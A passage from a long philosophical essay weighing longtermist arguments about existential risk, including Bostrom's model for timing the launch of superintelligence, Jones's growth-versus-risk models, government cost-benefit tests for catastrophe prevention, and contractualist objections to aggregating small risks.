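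There is a 90% chance of surviving, so the future as a whole has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.109 = 0.0981. Ending all extinction risk would raise this to 0.109. To get the same gain without changing the extinction risk, the chance of a near-best future given survival, q, would have to satisfy

0.9 × (q + 0.01 × (1 − q)) = 0.109

which gives a q of about 11.2%. Raising the chance of a near-best future by 1.2 percentage points would therefore do as much good as ending extinction risk completely. Bentham's Bulldog puts the equivalent change at 1.9%, but the smaller number follows from the model's assumptions and makes the argument stronger. Making a near-best future certain if humanity survives would raise the expected value to 0.9, a gain about 74 times as large as that from ending extinction risk.

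Forethought adds a less obvious reason to give survival less weight. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with an F of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with an F of 1% and a 38% risk. The average F is 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the world is 95% likely to be badly run, because most catastrophes happen in such worlds. The expected F is then 1.9%, so preventing the catastrophe is worth about a fifth of what it would be worth at the average F.

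The direction of this effect is uncertain. In the comments on MacAskill's post, one reader objected that competition between people, companies and countries has been very good for human development, although it also increases the risk from AI. A world with a single all-powerful government might be safer but achieve less, which is the same conflict as in Strong World Government. If the reader is right, the riskier worlds may also have more valuable futures if they survive.

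These models compare only how much is at stake and leave out how much anyone can do about it. MacAskill and Trammell think Flourishing has roughly 100 times the scale of Surviving and is 10 to 100 times more neglected. Most people badly want to avoid dying in a catastrophe, while few worry about whether their distant descendants will make a subtle moral mistake. But MacAskill and Trammell also think work on Flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable, meaning the same effort makes less progress. A single foundation can stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic, whereas rules for dividing up resources in space need agreement between governments.

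They treat the differences in neglectedness and tractability as roughly cancelling out. Taken literally, this would make work on Flourishing about 100 times more valuable than work on survival, yet they conclude only that it is at least comparable in value. This caution is sensible, because they regard tractability as their least certain estimate and say that if their case fails, it probably fails there. Their main reason for optimism is that a decade earlier, work on AI takeover and engineered pandemics also seemed nearly impossible to fund or pursue. Researchers then worked out what to do and founded organisations to do it.

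### Where existential catastrophe begins

Part of this disagreement is about definitions. In the blogger's model, most surviving futures achieve only 1% of what was possible. A permanent loss of the other 99% is surely drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition. Greaves suggests two possible thresholds for the fall in expected value, 50% and 90%. An event that locked humanity into a 1% future would reduce the model's expected value from 0.0981 to 0.01, a fall of about 90%, which roughly meets the higher threshold.

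If these poor futures count as existential catastrophes, the model's existential risk is 91% rather than 10%, because only the near-best futures, which have a 9% chance, are OK outcomes. Anyone who follows maxipok should then try to make a near-best future more likely, as Bentham's Bulldog recommends.

Forethought sets a much lower threshold. MacAskill and Trammell count a future as a failure to survive only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, where 100% is the value of a best feasible future. A future worth 1% is poor but still counts as survival, and improving it counts as Flourishing. They think people actually use the term "existential catastrophe" this way. The choice of threshold therefore affects how much of the work they recommend lies outside maxipok.

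The word "survival" is also ambiguous. In a written debate, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett 2025), the Forethought researcher Fin Moorhouse put the chance that Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct this century at much less than 1%, but he counted AI systems as intelligent life, even if they had killed every human. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, thought an engineered pandemic might be the most important extinction scenario, partly because another species might never develop a civilisation like ours.

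Changing the threshold for existential catastrophe doesn't fully resolve the disagreement. The 5% loss in Strong World Government isn't an existential catastrophe under any plausible threshold. A future locked in at 60% of its potential would also count as OK under either of Greaves's thresholds, although raising it to 100% would add a great deal of value. People who use a broad definition of existential catastrophe can agree with MacAskill about the worst futures in which humanity survives and still overlook these cases.

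### What people would work on instead

MacAskill and Assadi would replace the focus on existential catastrophe with a wider category, "grand challenges". These are events in which people's decisions could raise or lower the expected value of the future by 0.1% or more. Large existential risks qualify, and so does the choice in Strong World Government, which changes expected value by about 4%. The threshold measures the stakes of a decision, so a donor cannot use it to work out how much another $10,000 would achieve.

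Their examples include the legal rights of digital minds, the ownership of resources in space, and the institutions that govern while people develop artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what humans can). They worry about lock-in, when a civilisation's values, institutions or distribution of power become extremely unlikely ever to change. One response is to delay lock-in, for example by writing major treaties that must be renewed after a set period, or by temporarily banning claims on resources beyond Earth. Another is to improve whatever gets locked in, by spreading power among several countries and companies, or by encouraging people to reflect on their values first.

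Some of these proposals require a view about which values are better. Tyler John, a philosopher and grantmaker, said in the debate Tremlett hosted that trajectory changes are really long-term power grabs by people with a particular set of values, though he called this description cynical and oversimplified. The danger he described is still real, but it is smaller with asteroid defence, because people with very different values can agree that they don't want an asteroid to hit the Earth.

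MacAskill tries to avoid this danger by aiming for a good position from which to choose, instead of a particular ideal society. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines viatopia as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". He compares it to education. A teenager may not know what she wants to do with her life but can still see that a good education will give her more choices.

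He contrasts this approach with utopianism, which starts from a picture of the ideal society, and with solving urgent problems one at a time. Past utopias often look terrible to later generations, and he expects ours would too. Solving one problem at a time avoids that mistake but gives little guidance when many large problems arrive together and solving one quickly makes another worse.

MacAskill's list of what viatopia might need draws on John Rawls's idea of primary goods, things that rational people want whatever else they want. A society may likewise benefit from wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe, whatever future its members prefer. He would add conditions that help people choose well, such as keeping many futures possible and organising public debate so that better arguments tend to win. He also wants these arrangements to be difficult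 to overturn, but that is hard to combine with keeping options open because such stability is itself close to lock-in. MacAskill describes the list as provisional.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked with Ord on the expected-value definition of existential catastrophe, has proposed a similar aim, which he calls good reflective governance. He thinks a civilisation must get a great many decisions right to come close to the best possible future, and is extremely unlikely to do so by chance. A great future therefore probably requires a process that reliably produces good decisions. Once a civilisation was governed by such a process, it would tend to last, because people using it well would take care to pass on something at least as good.

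This gives people a second goal besides avoiding existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt doesn't think anyone should try to set up such a process soon, because nobody yet knows what it needs and an incomplete version might become permanent. For now he would encourage truth-seeking, cooperation, sincerity and moral action across society, and study what good reflective governance might look like. He suspects that most great futures would be about equally good, and is sceptical of most other attempts to make a lasting difference. So even someone who mostly accepts an all-or-nothing picture of the future can think that avoiding catastrophe isn't enough.

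Bostrom may not disagree with this aim. In his reply to Beckstead, he said it was promising to create a civilisation that could be trusted to resolve questions about values where possible, and otherwise to find widely acceptable compromises. That is close to both viatopia and good reflective governance.

### Can a rule of thumb be false?

Cotton-Barratt also objects to how MacAskill and Assadi argue against maxipok. In comments on their work in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, he says that calling maxipok false is a "type error", because Bostrom described it as at best a rule of thumb, and rules of thumb can't be true or false. The test of such a rule is how often it gives good answers compared with other rules that the same people might reasonably have used. For example, although some grey days are dry, "take an umbrella if the sky is grey" is a bad rule only if another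 practical rule would keep people drier for the same trouble.

A stronger claim is that nearly everyone trying to do the most good impartially should adopt maxipok as a guiding principle. He accepts that this can be false, has argued against it himself, and thinks Bostrom sometimes writes as though he believes it. He objects that MacAskill and Assadi instead test a precise claim about the highest-stakes decisions, for example that an action with 90% of the greatest possible overall impact must have at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact.

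A single action with a very large trajectory impact and a small existential impact would refute that claim. But it would not help someone choosing a project who does not know which action it is. Cotton-Barratt would give up maxipok only for practical guidance on finding better options. He thinks MacAskill and Assadi make some useful suggestions but do not show that following them would work better than following maxipok.

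He is right that Strong World Government does not refute a rule of thumb, since every such rule fails in some cases. But if people can tell in advance where a rule fails, and the stakes there are very high, they should write an exception into it. Plans that reduce risk by giving someone permanent power are an obvious candidate. Bostrom's own warning about how governments might abuse the rule is compatible with such an exception.

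The objection also leaves the stronger claims about priority open to challenge. Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk should be a dominant consideration is about how much it matters, and evidence about trajectory impact could show that he is wrong. His defenders cannot use that claim to justify spending nearly everything on existential risk and then answer every counterexample by saying that maxipok is only a rule of thumb.

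The main alternative in *Beyond Existential Risk* is to "avoid negative lock-in events, and improve any lock-ins that do occur". This covers more of what matters but is harder to apply. A foundation that funds pandemic monitoring can check whether the system detects outbreaks sooner. Before it funds a campaign for the rights of digital minds, it must decide whether such minds can suffer, what rights would help them, and whether an early law would make mistakes easier or harder to correct. A more modest rule would be to start with existential risk, look for major decisions that may soon become permanent, and refuse to lock in values or power for a small gain in safety. That would rule out the world government at a 1% risk, but at higher risks people would still have to estimate how much harm the lock-in would do.

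## The case for weighing existential risk by what it costs people alive today

Maxipok and the case for trajectory changes both depend mostly on the value of people who do not exist yet. On a person-affecting view, it is no loss if those people never exist, so existential risk matters for what it would do to the eight billion people now alive. Reducing it must then be weighed against preventing everything else that shortens or spoils their lives. On this view, the war Parfit imagined, which kills 99% of people, would be nearly as bad as extinction.

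In a note to "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom explains why it makes little difference to also count future people who will exist whatever anyone does. An action with large effects on the future also changes who has children with whom, and when, so different sperm fertilise different eggs. A woman who grows up a century after a nuclear war would probably never have existed without it. If her life is worth living, the war did not make her worse off, however poor her world is.

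### Forty years each, or a great deal more

The same essay briefly considers what a person-affecting utilitarian should do. If nobody now alive has any real chance of living to see humanity settle space, sudden extinction would deprive each person of about 40 years of life on average, or 240 billion years in total for the six billion people alive in 2003. Bostrom puts this "in the same big ballpark" as world poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing existential risk would then be very important but would not dominate everything else, and what someone should work on would depend on where she could do the most good.

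According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), about 170,000 people die every day. That is about 62 million a year, or just under 0.8% of everyone alive, so a year of ordinary deaths takes about as many lives as a 0.8% chance of extinction would in expectation. The ordinary deaths take fewer years of life, because many of those who die are old.

The answer changes if some people now alive might live for thousands of years. Because people have forecast technology so badly in the past, Bostrom thought in 2003 that it would be overconfident to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs, such as a way to reverse ageing, below about 1%. Even a 1% chance could be worth a great deal if the lives were long and good enough. Extra resources may soon stop making people happier, since Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money. But advanced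 technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, which need not lose their value in the same way.

Someone who accepts this wants humanity to avoid catastrophe and the technology to arrive before the people now alive die of old age, and these goals can conflict. A total utilitarian would accept a delay of ten million years to reduce the risk by one percentage point, but nobody alive today would live to benefit.

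### An operation with a high risk of death

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom returns to this conflict, with superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) as the technology. He thinks building it is more like risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison other writers had made.

His simplest model has two options: launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Such a person has about a 0.07% chance of dying each year, and someone who kept that chance for life would live about 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

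(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%.

The argument depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. The copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on Bostrom's website calls it "clear" that people will live longer if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while the forum copy calls it "plausible". "Plausible" is more accurate, because the long lives are an assumption about what superintelligence could do.

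The highest acceptable risk also falls sharply if people care less about years that are further away. With a yearly death rate m and a discount rate ρ, the rest of a life is worth 1/(m + ρ) years today. At a discount rate of 3%, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 and the 40 years about 18, so the highest acceptable risk drops from 97% to about 44%.

The simple model also leaves out who gets the extra years. Bostrom says in a footnote that x can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would therefore score the same as one with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Many people who would consider a gamble with the same odds for everyone would refuse to kill most of humanity to benefit a few.

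### How long to wait

A patient can also postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it. In Bostrom's timing model, p₀ is the risk of a launch today, and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate r. People die at a yearly rate m₀ of 1/40 before the launch and m₁ of 1/1,400 after a successful one. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes after t years, where

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

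If t is negative, the best time is now.

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year, which makes r about 0.105. The best time to launch is after about eight months, when the risk has fallen to 18.6%. Another year of work would lower it by about two more percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about four in five of them would have survived the launch. The extra year would therefore lose about as many lives as it saved. If the risk started at 50%, it would still be best to launch at 18.6%, but reaching that level would take 9.4 years.

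The table gives the best waits for some other cases.

| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

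The longest waits come when the starting risk is high and progress is neither very fast nor very slow. A long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast, and pointless if it is very slow.

For someone who also counts future generations, the main drawback of waiting is that humanity might go extinct in some other way first. Suppose the risk of that is 0.1% a year before the launch and negligible afterwards. If the risk from launching starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, replacing the 2.5% death rate with 0.1% raises the best wait from eight months to 29 years. The risk at launch is then just under 1%. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, looked at a similar trade-off for humanity as a whole. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble, and he worried that selfish actors who wanted to survive would accept even more risk.

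Bostrom's later models add discounting, better lives after the launch, and a mild preference for a safe short life over a risky long one. They also vary the speed of safety work, since researchers should learn fastest just after artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, when they can study the real system. In one case, AGI is five years away and the starting risk is 20%. The risk falls by 5% a year until AGI arrives, then at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for another year, and slowly after that. The best pause before full deployment is then about nine months. If people could also speed up the stage before AGI, the best plan, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", would be to reach AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

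The best launch date differs from person to person. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving extra weight to the worst-off favours an earlier launch. Someone who thinks that about seventy years is a full life would disagree, because an earlier launch would risk depriving the young of those years while the old have little more to gain. Bostrom suspects people think this way because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which better medicine could change. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

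He does not recommend a particular policy. Nobody controls the date, and a badly designed pause could move the work to less careful developers or become permanent.

### What people want for humanity after them

People alive today also care about things that a count of healthy years leaves out. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit points out that they want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. He says that in the surgery comparison, a utilitarian planner decides about the operation without considering the patient's wishes.

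Bostrom replies that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, and that AI might also help people understand the world better. He accepts that people don't want the world to end, but thinks this belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he left for future work that might never happen. This last reply is weaker than the others. Existing people want humanity to continue, so even someone who cares only about existing people has a reason to include that wish.

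A rough calculation shows how much concern for humanity's future could lower the acceptable risk. Suppose that humanity is sure to survive without superintelligence, and that each person values humanity's survival as much as the rest of their own life. The highest acceptable risk in the simple model then falls only from 97% to 94%. With a 3% discount rate, it falls from 44% to 28%. Concern for humanity's future therefore makes much more difference when people give less weight to the distant years of their own lives.

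It is unclear how strong this concern is. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites a survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber in which 23% of respondents thought extinction was uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when respondents were asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life now. Many people seem to care about humanity's future once they think about it, but their answers vary too much with the question to give that concern a precise weight.

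Another commenter objects to the person-affecting view. If earlier generations had followed it, he argues, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago. He also expects that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died, though existing people might lose no healthy years. Bostrom answers that governments still act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. They spend far more on amenities for the living than on nuclear waste or climate change, and they leave large debts to their successors. That is true, but it shows only that people give future generations less weight than themselves, not that they give them none.

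Bostrom doesn't withdraw his earlier arguments in the paper. In his replies to the critics, he says he would not defend the person-affecting stance as correct or as his all-things-considered view. He thinks its implications are worth working out because it might be part of a more plausible view. He says his 2002, 2003 and 2013 papers mostly did the same for the impersonal perspective, which also counts people who may never exist.

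Readers could still miss this condition, because the paper's conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this is true only if future generations don't count. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

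The economist Charles Jones asks a related question about wealth. In Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*, society can use an AI that makes the economy grow much faster but might kill everyone. His answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ) / (1 − θ)

Here c is a person's yearly consumption, and ū is a constant that sets how good it is to be alive. θ sets how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as consumption rises. When θ is 1, the second term becomes the logarithm of c, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When θ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

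Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, with a 1% risk of extinction each year, and society can switch it off for good after T years and keep the gains. Expected well-being is the probability of surviving that long multiplied by the well-being of the survivors:

e^(−0.01T) × u(c₀e^(0.1T))

The best time to stop is when another year's growth is worth no more than another year's risk. Suppose also that a year of life is now worth six times what a person consumes in it. With θ at 1, society should run the AI for 40 years. People would be about 55 times richer if they survived, but the total risk of extinction would be 33%. With θ at 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people would be 57% richer and the total risk would be 4.4%.

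If θ is 2 and today's consumption is set to 1, the utility function is 7 − 1/c, so life is worth 6 now and can never be worth more than 7. Even unlimited wealth would therefore not justify a risk of extinction above one in seven. If θ is 1, well-being has no upper limit, and enough wealth could justify almost any risk.

This limit does not apply to longer lives. Doubling life expectancy at today's level of consumption doubles the total value of a life whatever θ is, so it would justify a risk of up to 50% if people did not discount later years. Jones was surprised to find that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality. This agrees with Bostrom's result, because in both models the strongest reason for existing people to accept a high risk is the hope that AI will keep them alive.

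The choice between using AI and giving up growth is also too stark. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extends the model so that the economy can grow without AI and society can pause deployment to work on safety. Both changes weaken the case for accepting a high risk, because people who wait still get richer and may get a safer AI later.

### How much to spend on safety

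Even if AI development goes ahead, people can pay to make it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the US response to Covid-19, a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. The United States gave up about 4% of a year's GDP through reduced economic activity. Jones doesn't claim that this was the right amount. Many experts put the risk from AI at 0.3% or higher.

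American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). The protection lasts for the rest of a person's life, so people could sensibly spread the cost over a decade or two.

In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and safety. His baseline has a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He uses the same utility function, with θ at 2, and gives no value to future generations. The best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for the decade, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5% instead of 1%. When he varies the inputs at random over wide ranges, the best level of spending averages above 8% of GDP.

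The estimate of how well the spending works is a guess, and the result is very sensitive to it. If spending a year's GDP removed only a tenth of the removable risk, and the other inputs stayed the same, the best amount to spend under Jones's equation would be zero. His model is good evidence that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth a lot of money, but it doesn't show that anyone could usefully spend 15.8% of GDP on AI safety.

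### An ordinary cost-benefit test

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley begin with a list of projects that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, measures against nuclear war and research on AI safety. The itemised costs come to about $320 billion over ten years, which they round up to less than $400 billion. They then ask whether the US government should pay for these projects, by the test it already applies to road safety and pollution.

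They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and take most of their risk estimates from Ord. For the next century, he puts the existential risk from AI at 10% and from engineered pandemics at 3%, and the chance of full-scale nuclear war at 5%. Together, these give a 17% chance of at least one global catastrophe, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An American's chance of dying in one during the next decade is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

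The benefit depends on the "value of a statistical life", which comes from what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $7 million to save one life on average. The US Department of Transportation uses roughly that amount as its lowest figure and $11.8 million as its main one.

Shulman and Thornley assume that the projects would cut the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of a world population of up to nine billion, the calculation is:

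- Lives saved: 0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million Americans, or about 181,500 on average
- Value at $7 million each: about $1.27 trillion
- Value today, if the benefit comes in ten years and the discount rate is 7%: about $646 billion

The projects pass the test because their benefit is well above their $400 billion cost. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and their share alone is worth about $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley chose these inputs to be cautious. They think a 0.5-point cut in risk is a better estimate. Using that estimate with the main figure for the value of a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or twenty times the cost.

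The 0.1-point reduction in risk has less support than anything else in the calculation. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and judge whether the projects would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That explains what the number means but is not evidence for it. They also treat all of Ord's 10% risk from AI as a risk of mass death, although an AI could take power permanently and leave most people alive.

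Part of the case holds despite these doubts, because it doesn't require estimating the chance of an unprecedented disaster. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have happened about once a century, and each would cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% is therefore worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic projects would cost.

### If the risk is lower

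People who doubt Ord's estimates can repeat the calculations with their own. The table assumes that Shulman and Thornley's projects would reduce the risk by the same proportion, however large it is. Its last column gives the solution to Jones's equation with his other baseline inputs unchanged. The risks are not quite the same, since Jones considers only extinction caused by AI.

| Risk over ten years | Benefit of the $400 billion projects, cautious inputs | Benefit with the preferred inputs | Best yearly spending in Jones's model |
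|---|---|---|---|
| 1.85% | $646 billion | $8.0 trillion | 22% of GDP |
| 1% | $349 billion | $4.4 trillion | 15.8% of GDP |
| 0.5% | $175 billion | $2.2 trillion | 8.3% of GDP |
| 0.1% | $35 billion | $435 billion | Nothing |

With cautious inputs, the whole set of projects is worth its cost only if the risk is at least about 1.15% per decade. With the preferred inputs, that threshold drops to about 0.09%. In Jones's model, the best amount to spend falls to zero at a risk of about 0.24%. So someone who cares only about people alive today has good reason to spend far more on safety if the risk is near 1% and the work is reasonably effective. If the risk is closer to 0.1%, some projects will still be worth funding, but the case for the whole set depends on optimistic assumptions.

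### The gap between this and longtermist spending

For longtermists, the same reduction in risk is worth vastly more. If the future holds Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves 10¹³ lives on average. At $7 million each, those lives would be worth $70 million trillion. Shulman and Thornley warn longtermists not to multiply their estimates of lives saved by a government's usual price per life, because the result would justify spending that most citizens would never accept.

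Under such a policy, they write, a government could pay scientists large salaries not to work on slightly dangerous technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents never leave and train to restart civilisation. It would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Person-affecting reasoning rules most of this out, since the people paying would get so little in return.

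Yet Shulman and Thornley believe that a policy that only passed the ordinary test would reduce existential risk by almost as much. The best projects for preventing extinction also save many lives soon, so the government would fund them anyway, and each further project would then have less risk left to remove. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading beyond 1,000 people, and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does. The total risk is 1%. Safer research that halves the chance of the pathogen spreading that far would cut the total risk by half a percentage point. But if a detection system has already halved the chance that such an outbreak becomes a catastrophe, the same research removes only a quarter of a point.

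The main exception is refuges where a small group could survive a disaster and rebuild. They would save few people alive today but might save everyone who came later. Shulman and Thornley would let citizens pay for these out of concern for the future. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough to build extensive refuges.

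Their claim is most convincing for disasters that kill billions of people, because both groups want to prevent those. It is less convincing for existential catastrophes that kill few people. A count of deaths gives almost no weight to a permanent dictatorship, and even a fuller account of existing people's interests would include only the part of it they lived to see. Someone could follow the cost-benefit test carefully and still accept the world government in MacAskill and Assadi's example, because it would make people safer now and most of the harm would fall on people who do not exist yet.

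## The case for giving poverty, justice and suffering their own claim

A government that runs a cost-benefit test adds up the benefits to different people and picks the option with the largest total. A longtermist does the same but counts many more future people. Many moral philosophers think some duties do not depend on which option has the largest total. For example, an employer owes her workers their wages even if a vaccine charity would put the money to better use. People alive today may likewise have claims to rescue, fair treatment or compensation that no total benefit to future people can override.

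### Ten patients or a hundred million strangers

In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) imagines a philanthropist who can either treat ten patients or fund AI security research that protects a country of 100 million people. The patients will certainly die without his help and almost certainly live with it. Everyone in the country faces a one-in-a-million risk of dying in an AI catastrophe, and the research would halve that risk. It would therefore reduce expected deaths from 100 to 50, while the treatment would save about ten people.

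A contractualist would treat the patients. Contractualists such as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon ask whether one can justify an action to each person separately, so nobody can add other people's complaints to her own. A patient can complain that she will die without the treatment, while a citizen can complain only that her risk of death will be one in two million higher without the research. Arthur compares the complaints one pair at a time, and the patient's is always stronger, however many citizens there are.

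Curran gives an example in which this refusal to add seems right. A bystander can stop a driverless train before it kills a man lying unconscious on the track, but this will make the passengers late. Most people think the bystander must stop it, even if the train carries an enormous number of passengers. If small complaints added up, enough late passengers would outweigh the man's life. Curran allows that letting him die might be the better outcome, but she thinks it would still be wrong. No passenger suffers the total inconvenience, and weighing everyone's short delay against the man's death seems disrespectful to him.

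Some philosophers let complaints add up when each is serious enough compared with the strongest complaint on the other side. On this view, we can save ten people from quadriplegia instead of one from death. To decide what is serious enough, Curran adapts a test from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, which asks whether someone may refuse to bear the smaller harm to spare another person the larger one. Suppose Harry sees a child choking on the far side of a dangerous road. He must cross to help, despite a tiny chance that a car will kill him. A tiny risk of death therefore doesn't count against a near-certain death, even if there are 100 million such risks.

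Curran assumes that future people have the same standing to complain as anyone else, and she does not rely on a person-affecting view. Their complaints are usually weak because people today can rarely be confident of changing the far future. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, she concludes that contractualism is largely incompatible with longtermism.

A longtermist might answer that Arthur should think about deaths instead of risks. If the citizens' risks were independent, like their risks of falling off ladders, the research would almost certainly save about 50 people, each with as strong a complaint as a patient. But the AI catastrophe would kill everyone in the country or nobody, which means the research has a one-in-two-million chance of saving 100 million people and otherwise saves no one. So Arthur can't tell the patients that he expects about 50 other people to live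 because he let them die.

He could still say that a citizen's death would be as bad as a patient's, add up all 100 million possible deaths, and only then allow for how unlikely they are. Curran rejects doing it in this order because it would forbid ordinary risks. A new flight path might save many travellers time while creating a tiny chance that a plane falls on the only inhabitant of a remote island. If airlines had to compare his death with the travellers' delays before allowing for how unlikely it is, they could never use the route.

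The size of the change in risk matters a great deal. Harry could reasonably refuse to cross the road if doing so carried a one-in-ten chance of death, so a project that cut everyone's risk by ten percentage points would pass the test. The government projects that Shulman and Thornley costed would lower each American's risk by about 1 in 1,800. That is more than a thousand times the change Arthur could make, and people may disagree about whether Harry must accept a risk of that size.

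Ordinary charities also differ on this measure. *If Contractualism, Then AMF* (the Against Malaria Foundation) proposes comparing causes by the strength of the individual claims they meet per dollar. Suppose a bed net lowers a child's risk of death by 1 in 500. Her claim is much weaker than a dying patient's, but 4,000 times as strong as a citizen's in Arthur's example.

Curran admits that her reasoning would also count against many current efforts to prevent natural disasters, and that some readers will conclude that complaints must add up after all. She is reluctant to give up either the man on the track or the people at risk from a catastrophe, but she suspects that no moral theory can consistently protect both.

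### The reply from very high stakes

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill accept that people do not always have to choose the best option. They argue that people should choose a near-best option when a great deal is at stake, doing so breaks no serious moral prohibition, and the personal sacrifice is fairly small. They think these conditions usually hold when people in rich countries choose a charity or a career.

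High stakes can change what people should do. Most people reject Kant's view that lying is wrong even to save a friend's life. In wartime, people may have to give up luxuries, leave their families and risk their lives, which nobody could demand of them in normal times.

Greaves and MacAskill consider the view that small benefits don't add up. They test it with the cases of a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War and of people deciding whether to vote, join a protest or reduce their carbon emissions. None of these people can make more than a tiny difference to any one other person, yet at least some of them have a duty to act. The natural explanation is that many tiny differences can add up to a large one.

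In a footnote, Greaves and MacAskill concede that nobody in these examples gives up a chance to save many identified people. Arthur would give up such a chance. The Briton's duty shows that many small benefits can outweigh a person's own comfort or even safety, but not that they can outweigh the lives of ten other people.

The philosopher Karri Heikkinen also sees the principle about high stakes as the source of the conflict, and thinks longtermists should argue directly against views that limit how far people's complaints can be added together. This is good advice, because someone who believes that tiny complaints never outweigh a life will not change her mind on hearing that there are trillions of them.

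*In defense of stakes sensitivity* also replies that good people want to act well, not only to do their duty, so Arthur might have decisive reasons to fund the research even if no duty requires it. This is a good answer to someone who thinks longtermist giving is optional. But Curran argues that Arthur would *wrong* the patients by funding the research, and that objection still applies if he has reasons to fund it rather than a duty. The appeal to high stakes is more convincing when nobody has a strong individual claim, such as when a donor is choosing between biosecurity and an art museum.

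### Special obligations and past injustice

Some claims depend on a relationship or on past events. Parents have duties to their own children that they don't have to other people's, and a state that seized land may have to give it back even if the present owners would use it more productively.

Crary, a philosopher at the New School, argues in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (2026) that longtermists cannot recognise many injustices because they compare well-being from an abstract standpoint that leaves out history. Crary made the same argument in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023). Anti-racist, feminist and Indigenous movements protest against social structures that keep producing violence, and against the absence of reparations. Figures on well-being can show that a group is poor or ill, but not who caused this or who should remedy it.

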